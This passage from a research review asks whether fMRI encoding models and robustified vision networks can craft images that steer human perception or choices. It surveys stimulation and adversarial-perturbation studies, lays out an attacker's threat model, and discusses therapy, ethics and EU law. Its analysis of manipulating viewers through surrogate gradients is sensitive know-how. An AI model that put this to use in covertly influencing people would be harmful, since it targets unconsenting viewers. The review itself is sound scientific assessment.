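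A diffusion model has a similar effect, since its denoising steps tend to remove anything that doesn't look like part of a photograph. The random shifts and smooth wave patterns that Shinkle and Lescroart used provide a weaker form of the same protection. A generator also keeps the images closer to the training photographs, where encoders are more accurate. This may be another reason BrainDiVE's images activated the intended regions in 12 new people, even though Ruolin Wang and colleagues found that encoders fail on synthetic images in general.

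BrainDiVE uses a standard CLIP network, not a robustified one, and its images look natural because Stable Diffusion generates them. A convincing synthesized face is therefore weak evidence that the encoder's gradient is correct. A generator also doesn't prevent the encoder from making errors on natural-looking images, such as predicting high responses in word areas to the unreadable lettering in NeuroGen's images.

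A generator offers no protection against errors in the surrogate's gradient when the goal is to change a given photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice. Such a change consists largely of the fine patterns that a generator filters out, so its effect on a person depends directly on how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the brain's.

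## Does driving a region change what a person sees or does?

There is no direct evidence yet that the activity an image adds to a brain region can change what the viewer sees or does. The scanner experiments measured responses in the FFA, the amygdala and other regions, while the best experiments on perception used images made without brain data. No published study appears to have measured both fMRI responses and perceptual judgments for region-targeted images.

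Participants in some of the scanner experiments pressed buttons, but only to show that they were paying attention. Chong and colleagues had brain responses and similarity judgments from the same eight people, but for ordinary photographs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) cites an fMRI experiment by Han and colleagues in which early visual cortex represented adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues point out that this difference is necessary for behavior to be sensitive to the perturbations, but it doesn't show that behavior is affected.

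### Content, excess activity and percept

If an image made to target the FFA shows a face, a viewer's report of seeing a face is evidence about the image's content, not about the effects of FFA activity. Online raters' descriptions of BrainDiVE's images are this kind of evidence.

A stronger claim is that the image raises FFA activity by more than its visible content explains. If r(x) is the measured response to image x, one could define

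excess(x) = r(x) − average response to images that viewers describe in the same way

If portraits evoke an average response of 1.0 and a synthesized portrait evokes 1.3, the excess is 0.3. The descriptions would have to be detailed. "A face" covers both a blurry profile and a sharp close-up, and the close-up may evoke a stronger response simply because the face is easier to see.

None of the scanner studies matched images on viewers' descriptions, so nobody has measured this excess. Synthesized images mostly evoked responses about as strong as the best photographs did, which is little sign of an unusual response. But the researchers had picked those photographs for their high predicted responses, so the photographs may also produce an excess. In macaques, barely visible changes to photographs drove neurons beyond their usual range, so an excess is probably possible.

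An attack through the FFA would also require the excess activity there to change what a person sees or chooses. But an image can change someone's choice without excess FFA activity, because visual information affects decisions through many routes.

### Electrical stimulation of face areas

The most direct evidence that activity in face areas matters for perception comes from people with epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on a patient's brain to find the source of seizures, and can then pass current through an electrode while the patient is awake and talking.

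Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, studied ten patients, five with electrodes on the right fusiform gyrus, where the FFA lies, and five with electrodes on the left. The patients looked at a real person while a doctor either applied 2 to 8 milliamps for about 1 to 3 seconds or ran a sham trial with no current. All five patients with electrodes on the right described changes to the person's face. One said, "You just turned into somebody else, your face metamorphosed." Repeating the stimulation produced almost the same changes, but sham trials did not.

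Stimulation on the left never changed how a face looked. Four patients saw things like sparkles and moving lights, and the fifth noticed nothing. The left side had 12 face-selective electrodes and the right had 13, so a difference in selectivity does not easily explain the contrast. This weakens the case for treating high FFA activity as a sign that face perception has changed. If an encoding model averages over the FFA in both hemispheres, part of its predicted response comes from tissue where stimulation did not change how these patients saw faces. The left side may do something else with faces, such as retrieving names, but the procedure did not test this.

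Location within the right fusiform gyrus seems to matter too. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues, 2020) reported stimulation at 52 fusiform sites. Stimulation distorted faces at six of the 24 face-selective sites and three of the 28 others. Those three were right next to face-selective sites, so the current had probably spread. Nine of the 31 sites toward the back of the gyrus had an effect, and none of the 21 further forward did.

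When researchers stimulated the rear patch of one patient's FFA, his face looked distorted to him in a mirror, and with his eyes closed he perceived a face that wasn't there. Stimulating face-selective sites about a centimeter further forward did nothing. The rear patch, FFA1, is therefore probably a better candidate for a perceptual effect than FFA2, and it is the patch that Gu and colleagues targeted with synthesized images. But Schrouff and colleagues call the patients' reports anecdotal, and few patients had electrodes at the forward sites.

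Stimulation can also make a person see a face on an object that has none. In *Facephenes and rainbows*, Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017) stimulated the FFA of one patient while he looked at various objects. He saw an illusory face whatever the object was, and stimulating nearby color-preferring sites made him see illusory rainbows. The objects themselves looked unchanged. The researchers conclude that information scientists can decode from a region may play no causal part in behavior.

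Not every study found such effects. In *Perceiving electrical stimulation of identified human visual areas*, patients almost always noticed stimulation of V1, V2 and V3 but rarely noticed it in areas like the FFA. When they did see something, it was a simple shape or color, never a face. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but Rangarajan and colleagues suggest that the effects depend on what the patient is looking at, with distortions more likely for a real face and hallucinations more likely for a blank surface.

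A few patients instead suddenly and temporarily lost the ability to recognize whose face they were seeing when researchers stimulated face-selective regions on the right side of the brain. *Intracerebral Electrophysiological Recordings to Understand the Neural Basis of Human Face Recognition*, a 2023 review, describes these cases. Together, the studies are good evidence that some face-selective tissue contributes causally to face perception.

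### Why an image is not an electrode

These results do not carry over directly to images. A current acts on whatever neurons lie near the electrode, including ones that respond to different stimuli and would normally be active at different times, whereas an image activates neurons according to their stimulus preferences. A current and an image could therefore raise a region's average activity by the same amount but produce very different patterns within it.

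Electrical stimulation may distort a perceived face by disrupting the face network's normal signals rather than by raising face-related activity. A region-targeted image, by contrast, is supposed to strengthen the region's response. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient with electrodes in several face areas. Stimulating any of four face-selective regions made distant face areas less face-selective, including some in the other hemisphere.

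An image also reaches the FFA only through the eyes and early visual cortex. During stimulation, the patient's eyes and early visual areas still receive normal information about the face or object, but the FFA's activity no longer matches it. A synthesized portrait creates no such mismatch, because every stage of the visual system receives information about a face. An image that evokes excess FFA activity might create a small mismatch, but nobody knows whether it would be large enough to notice.

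Even a strong mismatch may not make someone mistake one thing for another. Schalk and colleagues' patient saw an extra face, but he still saw the object correctly and reported both. An image would probably have to do more than activate the FFA to cause such a mistake.

### Forced choices with small perturbations

Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that images made without any model of the brain can change people's choices when displayed briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, reported one experiment with brief displays and several with unlimited viewing time.

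In the brief-display experiment, 38 people saw a perturbed photograph followed by a high-contrast mask, which cuts short the brain's processing of the photograph. They then chose between its true category and the category the perturbation targeted, such as dog and cat. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. As a control, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its size and overall texture but ruins its alignment with the photograph.

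People made more errors with the intended perturbations than with the flipped ones (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 4 to 9 percentage points; Cohen's d = 0.66). But because participants had only two answers to choose from, the experiment can't show that a dog looked more like a cat. It may just have looked less like a dog. The perturbation may also have covered up useful parts of the picture. When other participants had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5 percent of the perturbed images and 8.9 percent of the flipped controls, which suggests that some of the effect came from covering up those parts.

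Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed three experiments with smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 levels. In each, nearly 400 people viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. The last column gives the confidence interval for how far their choices exceeded the 50 percent expected by chance.

| The two versions | Main weakness | Bias, percentage points |
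|---|---|---|
| A cat photograph made more cat-like or less cat-like for the networks | One version may simply be sharper | 3 to 5 |
| A photograph of something else pushed toward "cat", or with the same perturbation mirrored | One version may look more distorted | 5 to 7 |
| A photograph of something else pushed toward "cat" or toward another category | The question may seem nonsensical | 5 to 7 |

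The last design is the most convincing. Participants saw the same kind of pair in different blocks, and had to pick the more cat-like version in one block and, for example, the more truck-like version in another. Their choices changed with the question, so they can't have just been picking the more distorted picture.

The effect is reliable but small. With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the predicted image in this design 52 percent of the time, while a neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 percent of the time. People also made relatively few errors classifying single perturbed images, even at 16 levels. The perturbations therefore influenced how people chose between two similar pictures without changing what either picture appeared to show.

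*Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, which tested fMRI encoders with tiny perturbations, treats changes of at most 3 levels as imperceptible. But Veerabadran and colleagues' results show that changes of about this size can still affect people's choices. Their results don't show whether perturbations made with an fMRI encoder would do the same.

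### Large effects from robustified networks

In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects with bigger perturbations and robustified networks. They used nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. For each photograph, they computed one perturbation that pushed a network away from the correct category and eight others that each pushed it toward a different incorrect one.

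The main perturbation budget was an L2 distance of 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the image, a budget of 30 changes each of the 150,528 values by

30/√150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 levels out of 255. This is larger than the biggest change in Veerabadran and colleagues' unlimited-viewing experiments. But random noise of this size does very little, as the study's supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports. People misclassified 13.4 percent of photographs with random noise, compared with 11.6 percent of unaltered ones.

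The researchers recruited 119 people online. On each trial, a picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200, and then nine category buttons in random positions. There was no mask and no time limit on the answer. Occasional pictures of a plain circle or triangle revealed how often each person was not paying attention. If γ is the share of trials on which a person answers at random, and p̂ is how often they choose a category, the corrected rate is

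p = (p̂ − γ/9)/(1 − γ)

For someone who answers at random 5 percent of the time, the correction raises an observed rate of 58 percent to 60.5 percent. Most people had a γ of zero, so the correction made little difference.

Perturbations from a robustified network, at a budget of 30, led people to choose a category other than the original in about 90 percent of answers. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Perturbations from a standard network barely raised the error rate and did not make people more likely to choose the target category.

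The effect does not depend on a particular set of photographs. People chose the target category 51 percent of the time when the starting photographs came from a different collection of the same animals, and 55 percent when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. The method also worked for new categories such as koala and octopus, though less well on average. Networks robustly trained with a budget of 3 worked best, and those trained with a budget of 1 changed people's answers less.

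The networks are still imperfect stand-ins for people. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second network of the same type. Gaziv and colleagues also tested only one architecture, ResNet-50. They pooled the answers of different people, so the study doesn't show how much susceptibility varies from person to person.

### The same method can help people see

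In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) used a robustified ResNet-50 to perturb photographs, strengthening the features of their true category rather than pushing them away from it. In a task with 16 kinds of animal, people became more accurate as the perturbation budget grew. Standard lighting and contrast adjustments didn't help, although they changed the images more.

The team then used the method to teach people unfamiliar categories: four kinds of moth, several skin conditions, and benign or precancerous colon tissue. Learners started with easier images and strong enhancement, and the training gradually became harder. Everyone then took a test on unaltered images. Learners beat chance by a margin 33 to 72 percent larger than the control group's. If chance is 25 percent and the control group scores 55, for instance, a 50 percent larger margin would mean a score of 70.

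The learning result came from combining enhanced images with a better choice of training images, so we can't attribute all of it to the perturbations. The simplest explanation for the perturbations' contribution is that they made useful features easier to see. For example, the largest perturbations visibly enlarged the wing spots of one kind of moth. Gaziv and DiCarlo also worked on the learning study, so an independent replication of the 2023 result would still be valuable.

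### Are people just reporting what they see?

The main objection to these results is that a perturbation may visibly add features of the target category. If a robustified network turns a dog's ears and muzzle into those of a cat, someone who answers "cat" is describing the picture correctly, even though it started as a photograph of a dog.

A similar dispute arose over earlier adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people strange patterns that a network had confidently labeled as objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's 74 percent of the time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as color.

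In a test of this, people chose from four labels for each pattern. One pattern contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network had labeled it a volcano. The alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which could also have an orange curve. People agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time when the alternatives were chosen at random, but only 28.5 percent of the time with alternatives like these, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance. The choice of alternatives can therefore make people seem to agree with a network much more than they do.

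Dujmović and colleagues' objection applies to any task with a short list of answers, though they did not test images from robustified networks. Participants in the nine-category task could not answer "a dog with odd ears" or "none of these". When the perturbations started from pure noise, people chose the target category 70 percent of the time, even though Gaziv and colleagues say the images for some categories were often unconvincing. Some people probably chose the best available label for a picture that didn't look much like any of the nine animals.

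Gaziv and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. Their most relevant control blends the original photograph with a real photograph from the target category. At a budget of 30, the blend can contain only about 30/130, or 23 percent, of the second photograph, and it did not make people choose the target category. This shows that the network is much better than blending at finding changes that affect people's choices. But it might do so by drawing the target's most recognizable features, in which case the objection still holds.

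In tests at a budget of 20, the disruption was about as strong after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200. The errors were therefore not caused only by a rushed glance, but the same result would be expected if the new features were plainly visible.

The perturbations used by Veerabadran and colleagues are less likely to have changed what the pictures show, since people could still classify the images correctly. The two sets of results suggest a trade-off. Small perturbations bias choices by a few percentage points without changing the apparent category, while larger ones from robustified networks change most answers and probably also change what the picture shows. No experiment has yet produced the large effect while keeping the visible content unchanged.

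According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues had earlier trained a network to match recordings from face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to push images toward a target category. People and monkeys both responded as predicted. But the changes weren't subtle, and an observer could have guessed how others would answer, so this experiment can't separate the effect of neural activity from the effect of visible content either.

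### How to test whether the extra activity matters

A decisive experiment would have to raise a region's activity without changing the visible content of the image, then disrupt that region to see whether the effect on choices disappears. The OFA is a better target than the FFA because transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which disrupts brain activity with magnetic pulses from outside the head, has impaired face perception when applied to the area where the OFA lies. Rangarajan and colleagues note that TMS could not reach the deeper fusiform gyrus, where the FFA lies.

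The experimenters could start with ambiguous pictures, such as blends of a face and a house that people call a face about half the time. For each picture x, they would look for a perturbation δ that maximizes

r(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and |s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ τ

where r is the predicted OFA response, s is a face score averaged over several robustified classifiers, and τ is a small tolerance. The limit on s is there to stop the optimizer from simply drawing a face. They would make these versions of every picture, all with perturbations of the same size:

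| Version | Predicted OFA response | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| OFA raised | Higher | Unchanged |
| OFA lowered | Lower | Unchanged |
| Mirrored control | About unchanged | About unchanged |
| Face features added | Unchanged | Higher |

A separate group of people would then compare the versions with no time limit. If they described the "OFA raised" version as more face-like than the "OFA lowered" one, the pair would be excluded. Perhaps no pair would pass, which would suggest that the available encoders can't raise OFA activity without adding visible face features.

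New participants would view the surviving pictures in the scanner and answer "face" or "house" on every trial. If the OFA responded more strongly to the raised versions but the answers stayed the same, the extra activity would have no detectable effect on this choice. If people also answered "face" more often, the extra activity might be the cause. A correlation between OFA activity and answers would not prove this, because deciding that a picture shows a face may raise activity in face areas through feedback.

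TMS could test whether the effect on choices depends on the OFA. If it does, disrupting the OFA should shrink the difference in "face" answers between the raised and lowered versions, while disrupting a control site should not. Since TMS over the OFA makes faces harder to recognize in general, the experimenters would also need a second set of perturbations that changes the same choices but targets a different region. TMS over the OFA should weaken the effect of this second set less.

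The experiment would need many trials if the effects were as small as those of Veerabadran and colleagues. To distinguish a choice rate of 52 percent from 50 percent with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, one needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.02² = 4,900 trials

At 4 seconds per trial, that is about five and a half hours of scanning across all participants. This is a minimum, because it treats every trial as independent, and differences between people and pictures would raise the number of trials needed. For an effect of 6 percentage points, about 540 trials would be enough under the same assumptions.

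## Do these surrogates give an attacker a way around the missing gradients?

Suppose someone wants to influence strangers with images and has no way to measure their brains. An encoding model might help, because anyone who has the model can compute its gradients. But the plan works only if five things are true:

1. The surrogate predicts how people's brains respond to images.
2. Its gradient points in a direction in which the real response rises.
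3. The targeted region's response controls something the attacker wants, such as a choice.
4. The effect holds in people whom nobody has scanned, viewing images in the ordinary way.
5. The result beats a striking photograph, and also beats an image made with a plain vision model.

If the first four are true, the attack would work. The fifth decides whether it would be worth the trouble.

The answer depends on how much the image can change. Large naturalistic changes produce a new picture or an obvious edit, like BrainDiVE's faces, while subtle ones leave a photograph looking the same to the viewer.

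| Premise | Large naturalistic changes | Subtle changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicts responses | Well supported for a region's average response | Doubtful for standard encoders, open for robustified ones |
| 2. Gradient raises the real response | Supported, with a lot of help from the image generator | Probably false for standard encoders, plausible for robustified ones |
| 3. Response controls something useful | Not shown | Not shown |
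| 4. Unscanned people, ordinary viewing | Holds for new people in a scanner, not shown outside it | Not shown for brain-fitted models, though plain vision models do affect strangers |
| 5. Beats the alternatives | Mostly a tie with the best photographs | Unknown, and plain vision models set a high standard |

### Does the gradient point the right way?

An attacker who can make large changes can use a rough gradient, as long as it leads to an image that drives the region while a generator keeps the picture natural. Gu and colleagues achieved this in three visual regions of six people who had contributed no data to the encoder, and *NeuroVolve* reports the same for the amygdala. The groups were small, but the results agree across two quite different generators. The *NeuroVolve* team warns that its optimizer may exploit the encoder's errors on unfamiliar images. Some of an attacker's images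 would then fail, but this wouldn't be a serious obstacle.

A subtle change to an image needs a gradient that is accurate in detail. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that perturbations made with one standard encoder hardly affected the others, so most of these encoders can't have gradients that accurate. Robustified encoders are more promising, but the robustified network that steered neurons in macaques learned from electrode recordings in the same animal, not from fMRI.

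### From brain response to behavior

An attacker would raise a person's FFA activity only as a means to something else, such as a sale for an advertiser or a vote for a propagandist.

There is some evidence that brain responses can forecast sales. *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of packaged goods in which surveys best predicted whether managers would stock a product, but fMRI best predicted how well it then sold to consumers. If brain activity contains information about buying that surveys miss, a model that predicts this activity might help someone choose better packaging.

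Forecasting sales is different from controlling them, though. Suppose activity in some brain region rises when shoppers see a product they like. A designer might also raise that activity by printing a smiling face on the box, without making anyone like the product more. Once someone optimizes for the activity, it may stop tracking the preference that made it useful for forecasting.

Some marketers have skipped this step. An online demo called *TRIBE v2 — Creative Neural Scoring* runs an ad through Meta's public brain model for about six cents. It gave one ad 27.1 out of 100 overall, with 45.2 for emotion, 29.0 for memorability and 0.0 for "social". The model predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex, so producing a memorability score requires assuming which activity means people will remember an ad. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is unreliable because most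 brain regions take part in many mental processes.

Another tool, described in *How I turned Meta AI's brain scanner model*, uses TRIBE v2 to score web content for search engine marketing. Its developer warns that the scores are "directional signals, not ground truth ranking guarantees". In Russia, Neiry Research has developed an online service that predicts viewers' reactions to ads using ten years of neuroresearch data, according to Sostav.ru's *ИИ-модель предсказывает реакцию зрителей на рекламу на основе данных нейроисследований* (2026). These tools are evidence that marketers are interested in predicted brain responses, but not that the predictions increase sales.

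### Strangers under ordinary conditions

A model of the average response suits an attacker targeting a whole population. D'Ascoli and colleagues tested TRIBE v2 on four groups of new people. In the group with the cleanest recordings, the model's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of the median participant's own recording.

Ordinary viewing is the harder part of the premise to satisfy. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues and the *NeuroVolve* team, people lay in a scanner, kept their eyes on a central dot and did a task that kept them attentive. The pictures were 8.4 degrees wide, which is about 9 centimeters on a laptop screen 60 centimeters away. Someone scrolling on a phone probably sees a smaller picture and may barely notice it.

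Subtle changes would be easier to damage than obvious ones, because apps resize and compress images, and screens differ in brightness and color. Eye movements are another problem, since each view of a picture needs its own perturbation. In the macaque experiment that imitated natural viewing, the researchers controlled the sequence of views, but an attacker can't choose where a stranger looks.

Plain vision models work better as substitutes for the missing gradients than brain-fitted ones. Gaziv and colleagues changed most of the answers that online participants gave, without using any human data to design the images. But the participants looked directly at each image, expecting a question about it, and the perturbations were probably large enough to see.

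### What the attacker could do instead

Good photographs are easy to find, and so far they work about as well as synthesized images. Gu and colleagues argue that synthesized images could do better for less familiar targets. Some set of voxels might respond most to a scene that hardly any photo collection contains, such as a zebra riding a bicycle. An image generator could produce that scene, but a search through photographs would probably miss it. Their argument is fair, because the regions they tested respond to faces, bodies and words, which are common in photographs. Such an image would help an attacker only if the voxels it targets also matter for behavior.

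Another alternative is A/B testing, which needs no model of the brain or of vision. Websites routinely show different versions of a page to different users and keep the one that gets the better result. IEP Bocconi's *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* gives the example of an infinite-scroll feed designed this way to create compulsive engagement, without machine learning.

In security terms, an A/B test is a query attack spread across many people. One person gets tired after a few hundred questions, but a large website can show each version to a million people and count the clicks. This measures the behavior the attacker cares about, in the intended audience and on their own phones, so the first four premises don't matter. A surrogate would mainly appeal to someone who can't run such tests, or who wants an effect that clicks don't reveal.

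### The case for the route

An attack through a surrogate would be hard for its victims to detect. A company that runs an image classifier can limit each user's queries and look for suspicious patterns in them. With a surrogate, the attacker does all the optimization on their own computer, and the victim sees only the finished image.

The models are also easy to get and run. The BERG library's page for the public TRIBE v2, *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, recommends a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. The model's license forbids commercial use, but this is more likely to deter an advertising agency than a propagandist.

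The surrogates are also becoming more accurate. In tests by d'Ascoli and colleagues, their model's prediction scores rose with more training data, without levelling off. An earlier version of the model placed first out of 263 teams in the 2025 Algonauts competition for predicting brain responses.

Other kinds of recording might capture what fMRI misses. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves*, reports on an open-access model that predicts electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from a picture or text. EEG measures electrical activity at the scalp and can follow changes within milliseconds, but it locates them poorly. A surrogate fitted to both EEG and fMRI could in principle target when a region responds as well as how strongly.

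Finally, even a tiny effect could matter if enough people saw the image, because an attacker wouldn't need to fool any particular person. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest perturbations shifted people's choices by about 2 percentage points. If a subtle change had an effect of this size on a real decision, showing it to 10 million people would alter about 200,000 decisions. But choosing the more cat-like of two similar pictures is very different from choosing a candidate, so the effect on a real decision might be much smaller or zero.

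### The case against it

Most of a typical surrogate's gradient comes from its pretrained vision network. *NeuroVolve*'s second encoder, for example, fits only 1,024 weights and a constant per region to brain data. An attack through such an encoder is largely an attack on CLIP, its vision network, in a direction fitted to the brain data. Perturbations made with standard vision networks hardly affect people.

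Improving the surrogates by collecting more data would take a lot of recording time. D'Ascoli and colleagues report a log-linear trend, in which each doubling of the training data adds about the same amount to the score. The four people in their largest training dataset provided about 67 hours of recordings each, so doubling that would take another 67 hours per person. A higher score also wouldn't guarantee a better gradient.

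The slowness of fMRI is a more basic problem. Gaziv and colleagues' images changed people's answers after 200 milliseconds on the screen. The blood response that TRIBE v2 predicts takes seconds, so it combines the region's first reaction with any later activity, even after the person has decided what the picture shows. An attacker also can't use the model to target particular neurons within a voxel. The model's scores were two to three times lower below the cortex than in it, and the areas there include some that an attacker might most like to reach, such as the amygdala.

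Gu and colleagues add that adjusting images in real time, as researchers do with electrodes in monkeys, would be difficult with fMRI. They say working offline may partly explain why their control was weaker than in the animal studies.

At present, these surrogates probably don't give an attacker a way around the missing gradients. Public models and cheap computing make an attack easy to attempt, but they don't make it more likely that the targeted region's response controls behavior or that a synthesized image works better than a good photograph.

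### What would brain data add to a robustified vision model?

A brain-fitted surrogate has to beat a high standard, because Gaziv and colleagues' robustified network could already steer most answers to a chosen category. The researchers also tried to target two categories at once. A perfect image would have split the answers evenly between two animals. The results fell short of that, but the images often combined recognizable features of both animals within the same perturbation budget.

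McNeal and Ratan Murty found that fitting standard encoders to the same brain responses did not make their gradients agree. If fitting a readout emphasized the features a network shares with the brain and played down those peculiar to that network, encoders built on different networks should end up with similar gradients. The results instead favor the other possibility they describe, that fitting emphasizes whichever features best predict the recorded responses, including those peculiar to the network.

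Going through a brain region may also be inefficient when the goal is to change an answer. Let b be the probability that a person gives the answer the attacker wants. A small perturbation of size ε along the surrogate's gradient changes b by about

Δb ≈ ε‖∇b‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the true gradient of b. A brain-fitted surrogate has two sources of error. Its gradient differs from the region's by some angle φ₁, and the region's gradient differs from that of b by another angle, φ₂. If the two errors are unrelated, then

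cos φ ≈ cos φ₁ × cos φ₂

If both cosines are 0.3, the perturbation has only 9 percent of the largest possible effect. A vision model trained on category labels approximates people's answers directly. If its gradient had a cosine of 0.3 with that of b, the perturbation would have 30 percent of the largest possible effect. The real angles are unknown, so this only shows that brain data would have to offer some benefit to compensate for approximating those answers indirectly.

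Encoding models could help with goals for which few labeled images exist. A million pictures labeled "dog" are easy to find, but few pictures are labeled with their effect on the amygdala, or with how differently they affect the FFA and OFA. An encoding model is the natural tool for those targets. But an attacker who wants to frighten people doesn't need to target the amygdala itself, and could instead train a network on people's ratings of how frightening pictures are, which are far cheaper to collect than fMRI recordings. Brain data would help most where they contain information that ratings and clicks lack, and the grocery study suggests that such cases may exist.

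A fair comparison would use the same robustified network with two different readouts, one fitted to brain responses and one for categories. Both versions would have the same perturbation budget, and the same people would view the images. Neither of the most relevant studies made this comparison. Gaziv and colleagues used no brain data, and McNeal and Ratan Murty tested their perturbations on other encoders rather than on people.

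### Robust people or hidden gradients?

Some defenses for image classifiers only hide the gradient. They make the classifier's output so jagged or random that backpropagation gives a useless direction, but images that fool the classifier still exist. Security researchers call this gradient masking and often expose it with a surrogate model. If images made using the surrogate also fool the defended classifier, the classifier wasn't robust.

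Human vision may also have many adversarial examples, and people may seem robust only because nobody can compute the gradients needed to find them.

A successful transfer attack on people would show that these weaknesses exist. It would also show that hidden gradients are a poor defense, since the attacker would have found the weaknesses without access to the gradients.

A failure would tell us much less, because the surrogate might simply have been a bad one. Suppose that there is a 50 percent chance that people have such weaknesses, and that the surrogate would find them 10 percent of the time if they exist. After one failed attack, the probability that they exist is

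(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

which is hardly any change. If the surrogate would find them 80 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 0.17. Standard encoders' gradients agree so poorly that a failure with one of them is more like the first case.

Perturbations made with standard networks barely affected people, and researchers generally took this failure to mean that human perception is stable under such small changes. Gaziv and colleagues showed that this was wrong by using robustified networks. They also cite recordings from the primate visual system in which single neural sites were about as sensitive to tiny perturbations as the units of robustified networks are.

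It is not obvious, however, what should count as a successful attack on people. Human judgment determines whether a classifier's label is wrong, but there is no similar standard for judging people's own labels, so people who call a perturbed photograph of a cat a dog may be describing it correctly.

A clearer success would be an image that people misjudge at first but judge correctly after a longer look, or one that changes their choices without changing how they describe it. Veerabadran and colleagues found small biases in people's choices that come close to the second standard, but they made their images with ordinary vision models. No one has yet shown a comparable result for images made with an fMRI encoder.

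### Proposals for therapy

Two of the teams developing these methods hope to use them in medicine, but neither has tested a treatment. Gu and colleagues suggest that optimized images could become a noninvasive, personalized way to adjust activity in brain networks. They contrast this with deep brain stimulation, which requires surgery, and with transcranial magnetic stimulation, and say that current techniques have limited specificity. The *NeuroVolve* team notes that the amygdala, its target, is central to conditions such as anxiety and depression.

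Therapy is easier than an attack in some respects. A patient can agree to a scan, so a clinic could fit a model to that patient's brain. The images can look as strange as necessary, and they don't need to work better than an ordinary photograph.

But a treatment needs a stronger link between brain response and benefit. A brief change in amygdala activity is of little use unless the patient still feels better after the pictures are gone. A doctor treating anxiety would presumably want to lower the amygdala's response, and *NeuroVolve*'s synthesized images did not lower it significantly. The photographs with the lowest predicted response did, so a first clinical trial might only need to show patients photographs of outdoor transportation scenes.

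The evidence is clearer for raising the amygdala's response, which is also easier to misuse. But the images that raised it mostly showed faces with strong expressions, which advertisers and propagandists have long used.

### Ethics and law

Ethicists have begun to discuss brain models, but they often focus more on the training data than on the images people could make with the models. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) summarizes a January discussion of brain foundation models, which are large networks trained on many kinds of neural data. Members discussed privacy, bias and informed consent, including whether people can remove their data from a model after training. They agreed that robust data governance is critical. The summary doesn't mention advertising or optimized images. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley,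 Yeh and colleagues, 2026) also focuses on the neural recordings used for training, which researchers have historically collected in tightly governed clinical and research settings.

Rules about training data mainly protect the people who provided it, but the target of an optimized image may never have been scanned. Consent forms could help by forbidding the use of recordings to tune advertising, but it is too late to do this for datasets and model weights that are already public.

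The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, covers the whole chain of devices, data, models and business practices. The group, which advises the European Commission, warns that neuro-AI systems could "personalise influence, and shape cognition through continuous feedback loops".

The warning is about systems that combine AI with neurotechnology to monitor or interact with brain activity. A picture on a phone doesn't fit that description well, because it gets no feedback from the viewer's brain. However, the group is also concerned with the reuse of brain data to build new applications, which would arguably include a surrogate fitted to volunteers' scans. It acknowledges that many of the capabilities it discusses are unevenly developed, and it wants governance to be proportionate to present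 and plausible future capabilities.

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. IEP Bocconi objects that the ban "targets the vector, not the harm", because it doesn't cover a feed tuned by A/B testing without AI. The ban could apply to an image optimized with an encoding model, since that involves AI, but a regulator would have to show that the image was likely to cause significant harm by distorting people's behavior. That would be difficult while there is no evidence that driving a brain region with an image changes what anyone does.
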